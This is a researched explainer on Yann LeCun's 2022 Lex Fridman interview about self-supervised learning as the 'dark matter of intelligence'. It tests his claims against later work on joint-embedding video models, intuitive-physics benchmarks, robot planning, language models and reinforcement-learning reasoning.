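# Yann LeCun on the "Dark Matter of Intelligence": the 2022 Lex Fridman Interview and What Came After

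## What LeCun said in the 2022 interview

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who works on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal settings. He is best known for convolutional networks, a design for recognising images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and their joint lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, describes the field. At the end of 2021 he was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta (formerly Facebook), where he had set up the research laboratory FAIR in 2013.

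LeCun's second long conversation with Lex Fridman, *Yann LeCun* (2022), came out on 22 January 2022 as episode 258 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. They recorded it around December 2021. They mention that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held each December, has just ended, and that Meta should settle a question about FAIR's name by the end of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly a year later, so LeCun was discussing earlier language models.

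The episode takes its title from Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an essay dated 4 March 2021 that LeCun wrote with Ishan Misra, a computer vision researcher at FAIR. Fridman had already interviewed Misra. In that episode, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ishan Misra*, Fridman cheerfully described the goal of self-supervised learning as leaving a robot to watch YouTube all night and coming back in the morning to a smarter robot.

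### The dark matter

LeCun's argument depends on the differences between three ways of training a machine. In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as photographs tagged "cat" or "dog". In reinforcement learning, it trains by trial and error, using a reward signal that measures how well each attempt went. In self-supervised learning, it trains to predict hidden parts of its data from the visible parts. The hidden parts serve as the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.

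Text is the simplest case of self-supervised learning. Engineers take a passage, blank out about a tenth of the words, and train a large neural network to fill them in. A network trained mainly to predict text is called a language model. To fill in the words well, the network has to turn the passage into a useful list of numbers, called a representation, which engineers can then reuse for other tasks. By 2021 every serious language system started with this kind of training.

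LeCun told Fridman that supervised learning and reinforcement learning, then the most popular methods, were "extremely inefficient". (The episode's transcripts are machine-made, and one has "extremely efficient" here, which contradicts his next sentence.) He said supervised learning needs many samples and reinforcement learning needs a ridiculous number of trials. Since people and animals need far fewer of both, he argued, they must have another way of learning that machines lacked.

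The "dark matter" image comes from astronomy. Astronomers believe that most of the matter in the universe is invisible and infer its presence from its gravity. The Meta AI essay offers a "working hypothesis" that common sense makes up the bulk of intelligence in people and animals, and that AI had failed to reproduce it since the field began. By common sense, LeCun means general background knowledge of how the world works, such as that unsupported objects fall. Everyone relies on this knowledge, but hardly anyone notices it. The body of the essay uses "dark matter" to mean common sense, while the title uses it to mean the kind of learning that might supply common sense.

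Fridman asked how much knowledge it takes to be a house cat, and LeCun answered that he did not know how to measure it. Whatever the amount, it fits into about 800 million neurons, each with roughly a thousand connections. LeCun guessed that a cat learns almost all of it by self-supervision and only "a tiny sliver" by reinforcement. Astronomers can put a percentage on dark matter, but LeCun's "bulk" is a hunch about brains, which neither the essay nor the episode supports with a measurement.

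### The driver, the cliff and the baby

LeCun said that most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while a self-driving system cannot learn to drive properly even with millions of hours of simulated practice. He has used this comparison for years, with varying figures for the machine. The 2021 essay cites thousands of hours of data from human drivers. *Learning From Observation*, a short undated piece by LeCun, puts the need at hundreds of thousands of hours for systems that imitate people and millions for reinforcement learning. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

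LeCun himself raised the obvious objection that the teenager does not start from nothing. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and has spent them watching things roll, tip over and collide. LeCun accepts this, but asks how the teenager got that background knowledge when hardly any of those hours were lessons.

LeCun's cliff example shows what this knowledge is for. Someone driving along a cliff knows in advance that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over it. A reinforcement learner that starts with no model of the world would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn that this is a bad idea, thousands more to learn how to avoid it, and millions more to avoid it in every situation. The human driver has a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop, including the effects of one's own actions.

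The cliff example counts only against learning by trial and error without a model, and a reinforcement learner can have a model. The Turing lecture of July 2021 is more careful and limits the complaint about "far too many trials" to model-free reinforcement learning. The cliff is a good argument for world models, but it doesn't show whether self-supervised learning is the way to get them. LeCun used babies as his example for that question.

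In their first months babies can hardly act on the world, so they must learn about it mostly by watching, without practising a task or being rewarded. A month after the episode, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) described babies learning early that the world has three dimensions and that a hidden object still exists, then learning at around nine months that unsupported objects fall.

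Fridman pressed on two weak points here. One was that evolution may have built in the basic facts about objects, so that babies are born knowing them, as many cognitive scientists think. LeCun replied that these facts are simple enough to learn quickly, so they don't need to be inborn. He cited algorithms that learn to detect edges in images from the equivalent of a few minutes of looking, and experiments at MIT in which researchers connected a young ferret's optic nerve to the hearing region of its brain, which then began to process vision. These are evidence that machines and brains can learn the early stages of seeing, but they don't bear directly on whether a baby learns that hidden objects persist. LeCun does accept that drives such as hunger or the urge to stand up and walk are inborn.

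Fridman also questioned whether a learner can rely on watching alone or has to interact with things. "I agree and I disagree," LeCun said. He thought that learning to predict the consequences of one's own actions probably does require acting. Otherwise the machine would need some built-in way to learn from the actions of others, and he did not see how to build that. Curiosity, he thought, only makes learning faster. His concession about acting is larger than it sounds, because the driver at the cliff has to make this kind of prediction.

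### The cake, with numbers

LeCun explains why prediction should teach a machine more than labels or rewards do with an analogy he introduced at the NeurIPS conference in 2016. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning makes up nearly everything, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. In 2019 he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", reasoning that the data do provide a great deal of supervision.

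The analogy is about how much information the machine receives each time it tries something. The first two rows below follow what LeCun told Fridman. He gave no figure for video, so the third row uses a short clip of a common research size.

| Kind of learning | Part of the cake | What the machine receives | Raw information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Cherry | One reward for a whole attempt | About 1 bit, if the reward only says "good" or "bad" |
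| Supervised | Icing | One label out of 1,000 | Just under 10 bits |
| Self-supervised | Bulk | The next 16 colour frames, 224 by 224 pixels each | About 19 million bits |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely labels takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits. Each frame of the clip has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value. That makes about 1.2 million bits per frame and 19.3 million for all sixteen frames. By this count, one clip supplies nearly two million times as many bits as one label.

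That number is much too flattering. Most of those bits repeat one another: neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, a fact LeCun himself brings up later in the episode while talking about complexity, and each frame looks very like the one before. This is why video files compress so well. Much of what remains is truly unpredictable and also useless. LeCun's example is a camera panning across a room. A viewer can guess roughly what the next stretch of the room will look like, but not the texture of the floor or where the tiles end, and nobody needs to know. (Partly for this reason he had recently given up on predicting pixels in favour of joint embedding, a design that turns two related inputs into representations and trains these to match or to predict each other.)

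So 19 million bits is an upper limit, and the number of useful bits is lower by an unknown amount. But even if only one bit in ten thousand were useful, the clip would still provide about 1,900 useful bits, nearly 200 times as many as the label.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how relevant they are to the task. A reward may be a single number, but it bears directly on what the machine is supposed to achieve, and most pixels do not. According to Synced, reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, answered the slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture again in 2017 to introduce a technique called Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it happened to achieve, so that every attempt yields a reward. This weakens the claim that rewards must be rare, although each reward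 still carries as little information as before.

### Where prediction worked, and where it did not

Fridman asked whether filling in blanks could solve intelligence for both vision and language. LeCun called it "our best shot at the moment", but said he did not know whether it would lead to human-level intelligence or only to a cat's. The essay similarly describes self-supervision as "one step" on a path with many more steps to come.

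He was cautious because the world is not fully predictable, so a good predictor has to represent many possible outcomes at once. This is easy with words, because a network can score every word in a dictionary of perhaps 100,000. For "the blank is chasing the blank in the savanna", it gives high scores to "lion" and "cheetah" and low ones to nearly everything else. But nobody can list every video clip that might come next, let alone score each one. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that self-supervision had been "unbelievably successful" with language and was making progress with still images, but that nobody had yet managed to train a machine to represent the visual world just by watching video. He did not blame a lack of footage, because he thought YouTube already held enough, with some selection, to learn how to be a cat.

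LeCun thought it hopeless for AI to stick to text, even though the method works there. He said that text holds only a tiny part of what one needs to know about the world. For example, when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000", an imaginary distant descendant of OpenAI's GPT models, would never learn it. It is hard to dispute that text leaves out a great deal, but the claim that a machine trained on text can *never* work out what happens to the object is much stronger. It rests on the assumption that a system can learn only what someone has spelled out.

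### Three challenges and a rough order of events

LeCun said he listed three challenges in every talk. The first was to get machines to learn to represent the world, for which he proposed self-supervised learning. The second was to get them to reason in a way that is compatible with gradient-based learning, the standard method for training neural networks. This method calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal settings would alter the error, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. The third was to get machines to learn plans of action at several levels of detail, which he said he had no idea how to do.

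For reasoning he did have a starting point, and it came from rocketry. Since the 1960s engineers have steered rockets by a method called model predictive control. It needs a function *f* that takes the state of the rocket at one moment and an action, such as a burst of thrust, and gives the state a moment later:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A computer applies *f* repeatedly to a proposed sequence of actions, checks how far the final state is from the desired one, and uses gradients to improve the sequence. The rocket carries out the first action, and the computer plans again from the rocket's new state. LeCun counts this as a form of reasoning, and says the driver near the cliff does the same in her head with a much rougher *f*. Engineers write down a rocket's *f* from the laws of physics, but nobody can write one for crowds, water or the branches of a tree, so a machine has to learn it.

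The third challenge is planning at more than one level of detail, because nobody plans a whole day as a series of muscle movements. In an example from Meta AI's February 2022 article, an observer can predict several minutes ahead that a cook making crêpes will mix the batter, pour it and flip the crêpe, but can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only an instant ahead. A planner needs both levels and a way to pass goals from the higher to the lower. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (June 2022), LeCun proposed a design to address all three challenges.

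He implied an order for all this but gave Fridman no dates. Learning predictive models of the real world was the big challenge "for the next decade". (Meta's article, a month later, used "decades".) He said the most intelligent AI systems "don't have as much common sense as a house cat", and there was little point in worrying about human planning and reasoning until machines could match a cat. He was still using the cat example in his slides for a talk at Harvard (LeCun, 2024).

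He also thought the step from a cat's intelligence to a human's would be comparatively short. He said that whatever sets people apart from other animals "cannot be that complicated", because it appeared within the last million years and involves less than one per cent of the genome. He put it at number 634 on the list of problems to solve, with the basic physics of the world at number one. If that is right, most of the difficulty is in reaching a cat's level, and machines that got there might not take long to pass ours, though LeCun did not draw that conclusion in the episode.

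When asked about the Chinese room, a philosopher's argument that a machine could follow rules for conversation without understanding a word, LeCun called it ridiculous. His answer to whether machines could match human intelligence in every domain was "an unqualified yes", and he said they would at some point surpass it. But he said this was "not for tomorrow" and would take a long time, contrary to what Elon Musk and others believed. He added that some people at DeepMind had expected a quicker route but had since changed their minds. He spent only a few seconds on what it would mean for people, saying that it would give them more power and amplify human intelligence, and Fridman then moved on to the history of FAIR.

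LeCun and Fridman did not discuss the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. The phrase does not appear in the transcript either.

### Claims that later events can test

The times below come from the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. Judging by the chapter list in the show notes, the same passages come about six minutes later in the audio version because of advertisements.

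- 7:53: Self-supervised learning is the best available route to intelligence, though it is unclear how far it leads.
- 10:43: Nobody has yet succeeded in getting a machine to learn to represent the visual world by watching video.
- 21:35: No AI system has as much common sense as a house cat.
- 57:57 to 58:56: Training on text alone cannot make a machine intelligent, and not even a "GPT 5000" would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table.
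- 1:08:00: Several research fields, including active learning (in which a system chooses what to learn from) and "to some extent" reinforcement learning, will become "either obsolete or useless or easy". This holds only once researchers have worked out self-supervised learning of representations or of world models.
- 1:48:16: Machines will surpass people in all domains, but only after a long time.
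- 1:49:53: The result will amplify human intelligence. The transcript is garbled at this point, though the sense is clear.

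## Experiments on learning from images and video

LeCun wanted to train networks on video with the method that already worked for text, but a network can't score every possible next frame as it can every possible next word. Fridman objected that the number of possible frames is also finite. LeCun agreed, but the number is too large for that to help. For a single colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, it is a 1 followed by about 362,500 zeros, and it multiplies with every further frame.

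The easiest approach is to have the network make a single prediction. If training minimizes the squared error of that prediction, the network learns to predict the average of all possible outcomes. For example, if a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest expected error shows a faint ball on each side, even though the real ball will be on only one side.

### Two answers to an unpredictable future

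LeCun described two better answers. The first still predicts pixels but gives the network an extra input, called a latent variable, to represent what the first frames don't determine. One value of the variable makes the network predict the ball going left, and another makes it predict the ball going right. According to the Meta AI essay, nobody had fully solved the problem of limiting how much information the variable can carry. If it can hold the whole missing clip, the network can copy the answer from it without learning anything about balls.

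The second answer is joint embedding. One network represents the first clip, another represents its continuation, and the system learns to predict the second representation from the first. Training shapes both networks, so the representation of the continuation can leave out unpredictable details, such as the floor tiles in his example of the panning camera. The drawback is that the system produces no picture, so a person can't look at the prediction to judge its quality.

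The March 2021 essay rated joint embedding as the best method so far, but suggested that latent variables might prove better in the long run. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said he had "completely changed" his mind and now favoured joint embedding. He dated the change to the previous year and a half, though the essay was only nine months old. He changed his mind because a handful of new algorithms dealt with joint embedding's worst problem.

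### Collapse, and how VICReg prevents it

A network that is allowed to leave out details can collapse, giving every input the same representation. Its predictions are then perfect, but the representation is useless.

Contrastive training, the older remedy, also shows the system mismatched pairs, such as a photograph of a car and one of a dog, and pushes their representations apart. It works, but images can differ in so many ways that the system needs a huge number of these pairs.

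Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, found a way to do without the mismatched pairs. NeurIPS rejected the paper, which LeCun announced with some pride. The method takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies of each by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns the copies into two batches of number lists, *Z* and *Z*′, with *d* numbers in each list. Training then tries to make this loss as small as possible:

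ℓ(*Z*, *Z*′) = λ *s*(*Z*, *Z*′) + μ [*v*(*Z*) + *v*(*Z*′)] + ν [*c*(*Z*) + *c*(*Z*′)]

- The invariance term *s* is the average squared distance between the lists for two copies of the same image. It pulls the copies together.
- The variance term *v* looks at each position in the list and measures how much the number there varies across the batch. It charges for any shortfall below a standard deviation of 1. For each position the charge is max(0, 1 − √(Var + ε)), and *v* is the average over all positions.
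- The covariance term *c* adds up the squared covariances between different positions and divides by *d*. It charges for positions that merely repeat one another.

The paper sets λ and μ to 25, ν to 1 and ε to 0.0001. A collapsed network gives both copies of every image the same list, so *s* = 0. The values don't vary between images, so they have no covariance and *c* = 0. But the standard deviation at each position is calculated as √0.0001 = 0.01, which is 0.99 short of the target. Each batch therefore has *v* = 0.99, and the loss is 25 × (0.99 + 0.99) = 49.5. Without the variance term, the loss would be zero, the lowest possible value.

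A network could avoid that penalty by varying a single number enough and copying it into every position. The paper's lists have 8,192 positions, so *c* would be 8,191 for each of the two batches. The loss would be 16,382, far higher than the loss from collapse.

VICReg did well on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers trained a network without labels, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its representations. The classifier got 73.2% of images right, against 76.5% for a network of the same design trained with labels from the start. When they used labels for only 1% of the images and let the whole network adjust, the self-supervised version scored 54.8% and the supervised one 25.4%. These results are good evidence for LeCun's point about efficiency, at least for still photographs.

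### Can a network learn physics by watching?

V-JEPA, developed at Meta, applies joint embedding to video. It learns by predicting the representation of large hidden blocks of a clip from the visible parts. It avoids collapse in another way, by taking its targets from a second copy of the network that slowly follows the first and is never trained directly. LeCun said in the episode that nobody really knew why a similar DeepMind method worked.

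Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA with a method psychologists use with babies. Psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measure which the baby looks at longer. The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos that differed only in whether the event was possible. They measured its "surprise", the distance between the representation it predicted and the one it computed from the real frames. The impossible video should produce greater surprise.

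With no training on any of the tests, V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where guessing would score 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. The same was true of Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that take video. Because the language models produce only text, the researchers gave them a different task, showing them both videos in a pair and asking which was impossible.

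A smaller version of V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys after training on only 128 hours of unique video. This supports what LeCun told Fridman, that a learner can pick up basic facts about objects without having them built in. It is weaker evidence about babies, because training repeated those 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. The system also did well mainly on whether objects persist and keep their shape. It scored close to chance on solidity and collisions, where one object affects another.

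Meta then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 videos, made with a game engine, have realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and, in many of them, a moving camera. The videos come in sets of four, so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight ahead on a clear path, but not if a brick is in the way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

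| | Older IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

For most systems, the researchers tried about a dozen settings and reported the best result, which inflates the machine scores. Even so, V-JEPA fell from near-perfect scores on the older test's plain scenes to near chance on realistic ones, so whatever it had learned about objects mostly failed to carry over. People had little trouble with the realistic scenes.

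Limited memory may partly explain the low scores. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, while these videos last about ten seconds and hide objects for longer than earlier tests did. If a ball was last visible before that window, the model can't detect that it is missing. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a network hasn't learned that objects persist when hidden. A high score is also limited evidence, because the test doesn't require the system to act on what it has learned. LeCun's driver at the cliff has to apply her knowledge of falling in a place she has never seen, which is a much greater achievement than spotting the odd video in a pair.

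The networks may have been trained on the wrong videos. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three small children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on well over a million hours of video, scored 52% in the same study. The researchers suspect that children also learn by moving about and handling things, which is the objection Fridman raised in the episode. Their experiment can't settle that, because every system scored about 50% and the test therefore can't show which kind of video is more useful for training.

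### Planning with a world model

A system that only watches video does not learn the effects of its own actions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, added these in a second stage. In the first stage, they trained a network of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The network recognised 77.3% of actions in a standard test of motion, compared with 74.3% for the original V-JEPA and 69.7% for the best of the other systems they ran. On this evidence, LeCun's complaint that nobody had learned to represent the visual world from video no longer holds.

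They then froze that network and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The predictor takes the present state and an action and gives the next state, as the function *f* does for LeCun's rocket. The difference is that here a state includes a learned representation of the camera image, and no engineer wrote down the physics. To plan, the system works as follows:

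1. It turns the present camera image and a picture of the goal into representations.
2. It draws several hundred candidate actions, or sequences of actions, at random and predicts where each would lead.
3. It scores each candidate by the distance between the predicted end state and the goal.
4. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones close to them, and repeats this several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

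The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate human operators and had been trained on over a million robot recordings. In the second laboratory they also compared it with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they had trained further on robot data. The figures are success rates over ten attempts in each laboratory.

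| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

With only ten attempts, eight successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, but the gap on picking up and placing a cup is still too large to attribute to luck. V-JEPA 2 was also much faster. It took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took four minutes and considered a tenth as many candidates. Choosing all 18 actions in a pick-and-place attempt therefore took about five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos. However, Assran and colleagues set up both competing systems themselves, and as far as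 they knew, nobody had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before, so its makers might have gotten better results.

In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one action ahead, and no action could move the hand more than about 13 centimetres. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate goals, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. People therefore did the higher-level planning, which LeCun had told Fridman he had no idea how to automate. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

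### A simpler recipe and a proof

The tricks that prevent collapse make these systems awkward to train. *LeJEPA* (2025) replaces them with one requirement, that the representations of many inputs form a round cloud with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Checking this directly is hard in hundreds of dimensions, so the method projects the cloud onto many random lines and checks that each projection forms a bell curve. A collapsed network fails this check because its cloud is a single point. On ImageNet, simple classifiers on top of two networks trained this way reached 77.1% and 78.5% accuracy. The networks were larger than VICReg's, so the gain over VICReg isn't all due to the method.

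*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used the same requirement to train a world model with actions. The model has 15 million adjustable settings and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large, ready-made vision network, with competitive results. All the tasks were simple simulations: pushing a block into place, moving a cube, walking between two rooms, and reaching with a two-jointed arm.

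Two more papers followed in May 2026. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA must recover the quantities that govern a scene, such as positions and speeds, from images that scramble them. If each quantity has a correlation of ρ from one moment to the next, a faithful copy of it has the same correlation, but a part of the representation that depends on its square has a correlation of only ρ², and a part that depends on its cube only ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Training favors representations that change little from one moment to the next, so any distortion makes the representation score worse in training, and the best solution is a faithful copy, up to a rotation. Planning with that copy gives the same plans as planning with the true quantities, provided the way of scoring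 plans also ignores rotations.

The theorem's conditions are strict. The hidden quantities must follow Gaussian distributions and change independently of one another. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within their class of worlds, no other distribution gives the guarantee. The theorem does not cover collisions, on which V-JEPA did badly, because the motion of one ball in a collision depends on the position of another. The researchers tested the method in some settings that break their assumptions, but the proof does not apply there.

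The other paper, *stable-worldmodel* (2026), is about testing. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues point out that researchers usually test world models in conditions close to those of training, where a model can succeed by exploiting coincidences in its data. Their software lets a tester change an object's colour, size or weight, or the friction of the floor, and see whether planning still works. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), apparently referring to this paper, reported that today's models remain brittle. These tests come closer than the paired videos to what LeCun means by common sense, because they check whether a model can cope with changes such as a slippery floor, as a cat can.

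### The rivals that draw every pixel

Meanwhile, other laboratories continued to use something like the solution LeCun had abandoned. A modern video generator starts from random noise, which serves as the latent variable, and turns it into one plausible video without having to list the other possibilities.

Wiedemer and colleagues made the strongest case for these systems in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (September 2025). They found that Veo 3, Google's generator, could pick out the objects in a picture, imitate the use of tools and solve simple mazes by producing a video of the solution, though nobody had trained it for those tasks. Cosmos's 85% on the older IntPhys points the same way. Garrido and colleagues had tested pixel prediction with only one system, VideoMAEv2, and a stronger generator closed most of the gap. (Cosmos predicts a compressed code that it can turn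 back into pixels, so it is a halfway case.)

Generators are also becoming useful to robot builders. According to Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026), the video company Runway reported a correlation of 0.95 between how well eight robot control programs performed in its simulated world and in reality. That is enough to pick the better program, though it doesn't show that the simulation gets each movement right. No model scored above 52% on What-If World, a 2026 test of cause and effect.

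LeCun replied in August 2026 that generating video is not the same as understanding dynamics. In a January interview that Tech Times quotes, he had made the stronger claim that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future "will fail". The robot experiment supports him on speed, since generating every frame is a slow way to decide where to move a hand. IntPhys 2 supports him less clearly. Cosmos scored at chance, but V-JEPA 2 scored only eight points higher and nearly 40 points below people, so if the test shows that Cosmos doesn't understand dynamics, it also suggests that V-JEPA 2 barely does.

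### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue the idea at his own company, AMI Labs, based in Paris. He is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who once worked under him at FAIR, runs the company. In March 2026, AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, excluding the new investment. This was reportedly the largest first funding round of any European start-up. In early June, Tech Times reported that the company had about a dozen staff and no product, and that its research plans would take years.

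The company's own systems are therefore still not public. The three 2026 papers come with public code, but they list LeCun under New York University and none of their authors under AMI Labs, so they are evidence for the approach and not for anything the company has built. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that at a conference in Paris in July, LeCun was still arguing, as he had to Fridman, that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

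## Language models, self-driving cars and robots since 2022

LeCun's sharpest prediction was that a machine trained on text could never learn that an object moves when someone pushes the table under it. Anyone with a chatbot could test this.

### The object on the table

LeCun brought up the table while dismissing Cyc, an older project whose engineers had been writing out everyday facts by hand since the 1980s, hoping that common sense would emerge. He told Lex Fridman that this was "basically hopeless", and he expected training on text to work no better.

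The best-known rebuttal is a footnote in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI researcher on how fast AI would advance. Aschenbrenner lists LeCun's prediction among sceptics' claims that had failed, because GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease". The footnote links to a post on X and reports no test. LeCun had named one fact that a text-trained machine would never learn, but Aschenbrenner describes him as predicting that such a machine could not reason about physical interactions at all.

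GPT-4 did not change LeCun's mind. In June 2023, three months after its release, Business Insider reported that he had said such systems "don't have any understanding of the underlying reality of the real world" and were not even as smart as dogs or cats.

A model's correct answer about the table is weaker evidence against LeCun's claim than it seems. The example has been public since January 2022, so a later model's training data may include the answer. LeCun's claim was also about text alone, whereas GPT-4 accepts images and most leading models since then have been trained on both pictures and text.

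Asking new questions is one way around the first problem. The blog essay *My Bet* (2022) gave an advanced version of GPT-3 the questions that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had used to trip up GPT-2. The essay then used similar new questions to check whether OpenAI had planted the answers, and found that the company hadn't.

The table example can be treated the same way, because LeCun's "completely obvious" answer is only sometimes right. Friction can accelerate an object at no more than μ*g*, where μ measures how well the two surfaces grip and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.3, the object keeps up with the table until the table's acceleration reaches about 3 metres per second squared. Beyond that it slips, which is how the tablecloth trick works. A ball lags behind even when the table is pushed gently. A model that had only memorised "the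 object moves too" would give the wrong answer when the table is jerked.

Broader tests provide some evidence. In *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, West (2023) used the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of whether students understand Newton's mechanics or only know the formulas. GPT-3.5 came close to a minimal understanding, and GPT-4 did far better. But teachers have used and discussed the test since 1992, so it has the same problem as the table.

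*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), by Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, is a cleaner test. They wrote templates that can be filled with different people and objects, and used them to make 4,374 items. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, Ali turns left, and the model has to pick "the piano is right of Ali" over "the piano is left of Ali". The best of the 20 open language models they tested scored about 80%. People scored about 95%, and guessing would give 50%. The models did best on social situations and worst on physical and spatial relations.

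By 2024, text-only models had learned a good deal of everyday physics, though less of it than of anything else. LeCun was right that text contains little of this knowledge, but wrong that models trained only on text would never learn it. Text doesn't have to state that an object on a table moves with the table for a model to learn it. Removal firms' instructions, accident reports and stories about spilled drinks all depend on facts of this kind, and a network that predicts such text well enough learns some of them.

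### A victory for his method

Predicting the next word is a form of self-supervised learning, which LeCun favors. The success of language models since 2022 is therefore the best evidence for his approach, though the models learned mainly from text, which he considered too poor a source of information.

He did have a technical complaint about how language systems filled in blanks. In "the blank is chasing the blank in the savanna", the usual method scored each blank separately. But lions take larger prey than cheetahs, so the right word for one blank depends on the other. GPT models get round this by taking words in order:

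*p*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. Once the network has written "cheetah", it can raise the probability of "gazelle" and lower that of "buffalo". The formula gives a probability to every possible sentence without listing them, which LeCun said nobody could do for video.

Fridman raised the common criticism that filling in blanks is "just statistics". LeCun thought the argument was pointless, since intelligence may itself be a particular kind of statistics. He objected instead to the data the models were trained on.

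At the Paris conference in July 2026, according to Dina, LeCun granted that language models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams. In talks, he uses roughly the following arithmetic to compare them with a child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, for a total of 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 6 × 10¹³ bytes at about four bytes per token.

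The child takes in twice as much data as the text contains, so the text is hardly "tiny", as LeCun called it in 2022. Visual data are also far more repetitive than prose. If watching is a better way to learn than reading, the reason must be the content of the data, since the amounts are about the same.

### The return of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning became the main way of teaching language models to reason, although LeCun had expected it to matter less once machines could learn world models.

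DeepSeek-AI published the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The researchers started from V3's base version, which had learned only to predict text, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem. A program gives each attempt a reward *r*, mostly for a correct final answer, and then compares it with the rest of the group:

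*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the words of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, without showing the model a worked solution.

On AIME 2024, a hard competition for American high-school students, the share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its attempts also grew longer, and it began to go back and check its own steps, though the researchers had not taught it to.

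Reinforcement learning is the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, and it gives a language model about one bit of feedback for an attempt that may run to thousands of words. His objection that it needs too many trials still holds for driving, where a failed trial could send a car off a cliff, but a failed attempt at an algebra problem uses only a little computing time and does no damage.

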